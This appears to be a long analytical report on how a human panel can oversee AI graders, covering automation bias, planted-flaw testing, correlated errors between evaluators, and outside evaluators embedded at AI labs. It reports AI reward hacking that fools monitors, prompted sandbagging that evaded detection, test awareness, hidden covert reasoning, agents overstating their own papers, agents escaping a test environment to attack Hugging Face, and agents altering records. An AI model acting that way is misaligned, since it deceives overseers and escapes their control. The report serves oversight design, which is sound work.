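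The hotel review example is probably more relevant to grading transcripts, since a well-built AI grader may well do better than three people in a hurry. The bird example may be more relevant to judging whether the tests resembled the planned use, because the panel might understand that use better than any AI grader.

These averages also understate the value of approval in one respect, because they count all mistakes equally. The hotel figures would fit a group that, per hundred reviews, corrected 8 of the AI's 27 mistakes and changed 12 of its correct answers to wrong ones. For hotel reviews, that is a net loss. But if the 8 were dangerous updates that the panel stopped and the 12 were safe updates that it delayed, supporters of a red line would gladly accept the tradeoff.

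Generative AI does not seem to have changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers warn that this does not establish a cause, but it fits the idea that a panel should concentrate on the questions it can answer best.

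AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for *AutoAnalysis*. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from a different family check more. Anyone who cites the new figures therefore relies on AI evaluation much as the panel does. The 2024 figures don't have this weakness, and the two reviews broadly agree, which is some reason to believe the new figures.

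### Experts who received wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

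Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the score averages all six cases and the errors did no harm on the other three, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on each flawed case. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of each group used it. The trial had no group without advice, so it does not show whether flawed recommendations were worse than none. The doctors had taken a course on AI's weaknesses, but it did not protect them, which casts doubt on the AI Act's premise that awareness of automation bias will help.

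A fact-checking experiment comes closer to the panel's work, because the AI system was an evaluator. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters used an AI assistant to help them judge whether sentences were accurate. When the assistant was wrong, raters who saw its verdict with its evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than they did unaided. Showing raters two opposing outputs, as in a debate, seemed to reduce the problem. The panel's report gives a single verdict with reasons, the same format that misled the raters.

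Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared how a human examining committee and GPT-4o marked answers that language models had written for a Polish legal examination. GPT-4o, now an old model, had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it gave higher scores than the committee and largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee found by reading the answers itself.

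Doctors may also be less suggestible at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no systematic difference between the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not. Its investigators take this as evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot. But the comparison covers the notes as a whole, so it reveals little about how often the doctors would have caught a wrong suggestion.

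Warnings can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case that combined ratings from three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A panel could use a similar signal to decide which grades to question. But the doctors who saw the signal were relying on three more AI evaluators, and a green light on a wrong answer might have made them trust it more.

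### Two AI-written papers that their reviewers rejected

The doctors had to diagnose patients with an AI system's help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked experts to judge finished work by AI agents, which is closer to approving an update. They gave each of the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

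The agents did all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but both papers failed. The reviewers gave them 2 and 1 out of 6 and were confident in those scores. One agent tried a few ways to detect a problem from a model's internal workings and, when they failed, concluded that no such way existed. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". The other agent based its study on traits that looked hand-picked.

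AI reviewers had noticed many of the same faults. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. But it listed the worst faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. An approver who read only those reports would have thought the papers were better than they were, so it mattered that the human reviewers read the papers themselves.

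Two cases can show that experts are able to recognise poor AI research, but they are too few to estimate reliably how often experts do so. A reviewer who caught only 22 per cent of bad papers would still catch two out of two about 5 per cent of the time. Because both papers were bad and the reviewers knew an AI agent had written them, the study cannot distinguish careful reviewers from ones who would reject any paper by an AI agent. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the lack of blinding. They also note that the AI reviewers may have been judging quality or simply rejecting everything.

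The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions themselves, an advantage few approvers will have. Ordinary expert review is much less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues recall that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. The panel's members have no answer of their own to compare with the report, so they are more like those committees than like the original authors.

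### Whether a weak check is worse than none

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that requiring human approval is harmful when approvers miss most errors. Many policies let a government agency use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. Green found that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. The condition then makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the overseer when it fails. Elish also objected that the overseer takes the blame, but Green adds that the agency might never have adopted the system without an overseer.

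Green would be right about the panel if the comfort of having it led the developer to propose enough extra dangerous updates to outweigh those it stopped. Suppose the panel stops 20 per cent of dangerous updates, so 80 per cent get through. If the developer then proposes over 25 per cent more of them than before, more will get through than with no panel at all. Whether the panel does harm also depends on the legal alternative. A weak approval requirement could allow updates that a ban on self-improvement would have prevented, but if there would otherwise be no rule, even a weak panel might stop some dangerous updates.

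Researchers who design oversight accept much of this. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. They see this as a reason to design oversight better, and would judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a signature alone would count for nothing. They also divide the work, so that one person might check individual outputs while developers look for patterns across many outputs and compliance officers enforce the rules. The panel would then not have to catch every wrong grade if another team tracked the grader's mistakes and could take it out of use.

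In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with relevant expertise to oversee an AI system that marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each, and many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline cases. This is useful advice for a panel, but the study recorded participants' opinions of each approach and did not show which one caught more mistakes.

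Green proposed that the agency should have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should review both before the agency adopts it. Engineers have begun to build tools for gathering such evidence. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests an AI system together with its rules for human review on cases set aside for testing. It compared two systems that audited medical records with almost the same accuracy, 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. To reach a target of 76 per cent, the first needed people to review 39.2 per cent of cases and the second 29.6 per cent. But the method takes a model of the human reviewer as an input, so Green's objection stands until a developer can show how many errors real reviewers catch.

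### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

Mitchell and colleagues report that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The obvious remedy is to have reviewers write down their assessment before seeing the AI's, then explain any change of mind. Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025), in *DOCUEVAL*, describe a document evaluation tool that enforces this order and shows the two assessments side by side. They demonstrate it on one research paper and do not measure whether reviewers catch more errors with it.

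Researchers already work in this order when they check AI graders. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), people marked 450 answers without seeing an AI judge's verdicts. They found errors in 22 of the 225 answers the judge had passed, nearly 10 per cent. However, they had the correct answers to compare against, which an approver would not. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), reviewers who could not see the AI judge's verdicts agreed with it 93.3 per cent of the time, the same rate at which they agreed with each other. A disagreement between a reviewer and a grader therefore does not always mean the grader is wrong.

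Neither team compared these reviewers with others who had seen the verdicts first, so the evidence for this remedy is mainly the anchoring research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. The fact-checking experiment offers some indirect support, because raters did better without the assistant on the sentences it got wrong. Writing down their unaided answers would have kept a record of them, but a rater might still have abandoned a correct answer after reading the assistant's reasons.

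Before opening the report, each member of the hypothetical panel could grade 20 transcripts in an hour, though the panel could not grade all 10,000. Members could also write down beforehand what result would make them refuse to sign off and which tests they expect to see, so that they notice gaps in the report.

These notes would also help a regulator tell reliance from delegation. If the members' first assessments often differ from the report but they defer to it every time without a good reason, they have probably delegated the decision.

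### Planting known flaws

A developer can directly measure how many errors its approvers catch by planting some. For example, it could take 30 transcripts that people have confirmed as dangerous, mark them as passed, mix them with 120 harmless ones and give them all to a reviewer. Reading all 150 would take about seven and a half hours. Without the harmless transcripts, a reviewer who flagged everything would get a perfect score.

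If the reviewer misses a share m of such flaws, and each catch is independent of the others, the chance of catching all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the largest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95 per cent confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A reviewer who catches all 30 planted flaws could still miss up to 9.5 per cent of similar flaws. Missing one of the 30 raises that bound to about 15 per cent. For a reviewer who catches all 60 flaws in a larger test, the bound is 4.9 per cent. The larger test takes 15 hours if the proportion of harmless transcripts stays the same.

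The bound covers only flaws similar to the planted ones, and there are good reasons to expect real flaws to differ. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers, shows how researchers usually create planted flaws. A language model proposed changes to research papers, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted a table, and the team inserted them by find-and-replace. The team then checked that a reviewer could detect each one. This is sensible for a fair test, but it excludes every flaw that reviewers could not see. Find-and-replace also could not have produced the faults in Kirgis and colleagues' two papers, which lay in how the agents chose their data and what they concluded from it.

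The grader makes the difference larger because, in real use, it removes most of the obvious dangers before the panel sees anything. The ones it passes by mistake will therefore tend to be harder to spot than a random selection. Planted flaws are also too common. Finding one in every five transcripts gives a reviewer good reason to stay alert, but a reviewer may be skimming if a dangerous transcript appears only after 500 harmless ones.

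Suppose only half of the real flaws resemble the planted ones, and there is no evidence about the other half. The reviewer with the perfect score could miss 9.5 per cent of the first half and all of the second, or about 55 per cent overall. Planting more flaws of the same kind would never bring that figure below 50 per cent.

Real cases avoid some of these problems. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes that an AI judge rate every case and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of case where the judge's ratings are hardest to predict. This finds the judge's real mistakes, but only those that people can recognise. A developer could also reuse misconduct it has already caught. Chen and colleagues' monitoring found 39 methods in which an agent had cheated. A reviewer who caught all 39 when they were mixed with ordinary methods would have a miss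 rate of at most 7.4 per cent for cheating of that kind. People would have to confirm the 39 first, because Claude Opus 4.8 identified them.

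## Whether AI evaluators err independently of the systems they assess

Approvers who can't catch the grader's mistakes themselves could ask for a second AI evaluator to check it. The second evaluator helps less if its errors are correlated with the grader's, meaning that the two err on the same cases more often than they would by chance. A grader can also share errors with the model it grades. If both have learned the same falsehood, the grader will accept the model's mistake.

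### How much a second evaluator adds

Suppose two evaluators each miss a flaw with probability q. Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, so that each evaluator's result has an average of q and a variance of q(1 − q). The correlation r between their misses is the excess of joint misses over what chance would produce, divided by that variance:

r = (chance that both miss − q²) / (q(1 − q))

Rearranging this gives the earlier formula for validators, applied to two evaluators:

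chance that both miss = q² + r × q(1 − q)

If two evaluators each miss 10 per cent of flaws, they both miss the same flaw 1 per cent of the time when their misses are independent, and 5.5 per cent of the time when the correlation between their misses is 0.5.

If a flaw has already got past the first evaluator, the second misses it with probability q + r(1 − q), which is 10 per cent if their errors are independent and 55 per cent if r is 0.5. In the second case, an evaluator that catches nine flaws in ten overall would catch fewer than half of those the first one missed, which are the flaws the panel needs it to catch. A weaker evaluator might be a better choice if its errors were independent of the first evaluator's. If it missed 20 per cent of flaws, only 2 per cent would get past both.

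Adding evaluators doesn't help with flaws that all of them overlook, as the earlier example with validators showed, and it produces more false alarms. If ten evaluators each independently raise a false alarm on 5 per cent of safe updates, and any one alarm stops an update, they will stop about 40 per cent of safe updates. A majority vote would prevent most of these stops, but it would also overrule a single evaluator that had caught a flaw the others missed.

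### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The data covered 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard.

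Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so random choices among them would agree a third of the time, but the models agreed about 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. The team found the same tendency when 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs.

On Helm, a developer would hardly have reduced shared mistakes by getting its grader from another company. According to the team's regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer in about 60 per cent of the cases where both erred, compared with about 62 per cent for two from the same company. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure would rise to about 74 per cent even if they came from different companies. Switching companies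 would have helped more on the Hugging Face data, where sharing a company added about 7 percentage points, sharing an architecture about 8, and the same increase in accuracy 5.

Models from different companies can also share errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A developer who buys a second grader from a new supplier could therefore get something close to a copy of the first.

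These agreement rates can't be used as r in the formula, because they measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, while r measures whether two evaluators fail on the same cases. But they matter directly when a grader has to decide whether a model's answer is right. Suppose the grader accepts answers that match its own and would also miss half of the questions the model got wrong. It would accept 30 per cent of the model's mistakes if it chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 17 per cent if it chose at random among three wrong answers.

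Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this problem grows as models improve. They needed a measure that would not mistake high accuracy for similarity, since two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions by chance alone. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

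The similarity measure is 0 when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. It counts two models as disagreeing when they choose different wrong answers, and it accounts for each model's confidence. Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This held in every subject category, and question difficulty explained little of it.

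Both studies used the Hugging Face leaderboard, so their data partly overlap, but Kim and colleagues found the same trend on Helm and in the CV ratings. A bigger weakness is that nearly all the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions answered by models that are now old. Two current graders might share more or fewer blind spots about deception than these models shared about chemistry.

### Judges that favour models like themselves

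Researchers first noticed the problem as self-preference, when studies from 2024 found that language models overrated their own output. Some leaderboards responded by leaving the judge model out of the ranking, and Goel and colleagues tested whether that was enough. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. Nine judge models, some of which were also among the 39, marked the written answers without seeing the correct ones. The multiple-choice answers showed how accurate each model was and how similar its mistakes were to each judge's.

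The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. One judge, the largest model in the Qwen2.5 family, wrongly ranked a small Qwen model above a Llama model from Meta, marking them 71 and 67 per cent correct respectively. On the multiple-choice version, the Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

The figure of 0.84 exaggerates the bias, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher marks. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.45 for the four largest judges and between 0.60 and 0.65 for the five smaller ones, though all remained statistically significant. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading, because similarity seems to bias better judges less. But better models may also make more similar mistakes, and the study can't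 show which effect will matter more in future.

Kim and colleagues found a related pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. The judge overrated less accurate models, in some cases especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. These errors follow partly from using a fixed answer key, which gives the judge no chance to revise its answer after reading another model's reasoning.

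There is also evidence that different models have complementary knowledge. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels produced by smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved most on tasks where its mistakes differed most from the smaller one's. Training on the smaller model's labels even helped with questions that the larger model got wrong when trained on correct answers instead. Among those questions, the larger model trained on the smaller one's labels correctly answered 42 per cent of the ones that the smaller model had got right.

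Combining evaluators may also help in practice. In the earlier trial of warnings, doctors did better when they saw a signal based on ratings from three other language models, but they were also shown benchmark accuracy alongside it, which may explain part of the gain.

More recent evidence comes from developers' disclosures about their own graders. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested its training monitors on known reward hacks, which are ways for a model to score well without doing the task properly. The monitors reliably caught about 90 per cent of them. One of the hacks they missed was to state a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it, and a second grader with the same weakness would not have helped.

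Anthropic's automated evaluations also failed to find severe misalignment in a model nicknamed Hacker-Opus, which puts a high score ahead of what its developers want. The same model had a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of a real attack from July 2026, in which OpenAI's internal agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Automated tests can therefore pass a model with a serious fault, but this case doesn't show that the evaluators missed the fault because they were related to the model.

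### Measuring the overlap with human labels

Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known correct answers, since a judge's error rate on one model may not apply to another. The panel could extend this to pairs of graders. Suppose people confirm that 200 transcripts are dangerous, and two graders each miss 20 of them. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same transcript in about two cases. If they do so in 11, the joint miss rate is 5.5 per cent and the correlation between their errors, r, is about 0.5. Reading the 200 transcripts would take ten hours at three minutes each, and the panel would learn whether the second grader was worth having.

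Two graders can have a high r without having learned from the same data, because some transcripts are hard for everybody and both graders may fail on those. Human experts would probably fail on some of them too. The panel can test for this by having people who worked without AI grade the 11 transcripts that both graders missed, mixed with others so that the readers don't know which is which. If the readers spot most of the dangers easily, the graders share a weakness that people don't have, and adding a human reviewer for that kind of case would help more than adding a third grader.

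Like other human checks, the labels may be wrong. Kim and colleagues treated their own labels for 450 pairs of CVs and job descriptions as correct, but acknowledged that such judgments are subjective.

### When the model recognises the test

In the cases so far, evaluators misread good evidence. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the evidence itself misleading, because the model may then behave differently than it would in real use. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, refers to joint work with OpenAI demonstrating that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

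Charnock and colleagues collect several recent findings. When OpenAI trained its o3 model to be more capable, the share of cases in which its written reasoning mentioned an evaluation rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. OpenAI has also reported that its newer model Astra, when prompted to do so, could deliberately underperform on tests in ways that monitors built to catch this did not detect. Because Astra was prompted, this result shows what it can do, not what it tends to do.

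The o3 figure covers only what the model wrote down, so it could be too low if the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. Apollo has found that reasoning about covert misbehaviour can become more common during training and then disappear from view, because the model either stops writing it out or learns to phrase it innocently. A lower figure for a later model could therefore mean that the problem had shrunk or that it had become harder to detect.

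Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had caused 8 per cent of training episodes to reward a model partly for what it wrote in its private reasoning, which might teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader. Astra is much better than an earlier OpenAI model at completing tasks without written reasoning, which would leave evaluators less to read.

Evaluation awareness affects human and AI evaluators equally. If the updated model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the transcript shows good behaviour, and an expert who marks it harmless has graded it correctly. The mistake comes afterwards, when the panel assumes that the model will behave the same way in real use. Let h be the share of flaws that the model hides in this way. The chance that both evaluators miss a flaw becomes

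h + (1 − h) × (q² + r × q(1 − q))

If the model hides 20 per cent of its flaws from both evaluators, and each independently misses 10 per cent of the rest, 20.8 per cent of the flaws will escape both. Replacing them with a hundred readers who catch every flaw that isn't hidden would lower that only to 20 per cent.

A panel that is worried about a model recognising when it is being tested needs evidence besides tests of the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this evaluation awareness as one of three reasons why such tests are not enough. Versions saved during training may show behaviour that the final one no longer shows, and records of real work inside the company may show what the model does when it is not being tested. Only the developer has that material, so outsiders who want to check it have to work inside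 the company.

### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

A single METR employee was the first to do so, spending three weeks in March 2026 testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, including that the monitoring missed every call to a subagent, a helper that another agent starts. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

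In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators on a continuing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company too. Both companies also signed a White House accord that month pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and all of these arrangements are voluntary.

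Anthropic was the first to give outside evaluators employee-level access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had begun to receive it. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

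Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for its evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic lists independence as a requirement and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company.

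The redactions in METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic show how much still depends on the developer. Anthropic justified them by saying the information could help other developers go faster, which may be true. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose which important evidence it couldn't discuss, but readers still have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's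 researchers.

The fourth, the non-profit Transluce, is due to begin a six-week pilot in early December. It will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, which is close to what the panel needs to know about its grader. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, and may run some of its own tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. An approver on that committee would therefore know more than the public about these internal models, which might help to build their successors.

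Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and critics have made the same complaint about the whole programme. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who noted that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. It also quotes a condition that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

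### Whether the outsiders use AI evaluators too

METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack to review, along with 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. At ten seconds each, the messages alone would have taken one person more than 3,300 hours to read. The investigators used AI agents instead, at a cost of roughly $400,000.

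Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the investigators' report, in which they admitted that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents with much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the criticism comes from the investigators.

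Outside evaluators who delegate work to an AI are still useful, because they can be independent in ways that a second AI grader is not. METR and Redwood Research asked how OpenAI had put together the data they received, and requested a fuller set of transcripts when they saw the data's limitations. An AI grader that receives 10,000 files will usually just grade them. The outside evaluators also had no stake in a favourable answer, and they published an unflattering account of their own methods.

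None of that makes their AI agents' errors independent of the developer's. If an outside team used Claude to analyse Claude's transcripts, it would have different interests from Anthropic but could have the same blind spots as Anthropic's graders. Outsiders are also affected by faults in the records. In the Hugging Face investigation, about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the team reviewed, agents had used methods that could make the record differ from what they had done. A human reader would have had the same faulty records as an AI one.

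A panel that receives an outside report can ask which models analysed the transcripts, who chose the transcripts, and how many of the important findings a person confirmed in the original files. The panel also has to ask how old the answers are. Charnock and colleagues warn that findings about monitoring go out of date quickly because developers keep changing their systems, and they recommend continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every three months. If a developer approves updates more often than that, some sign-offs will rest on an outside assessment of an earlier version of the system.
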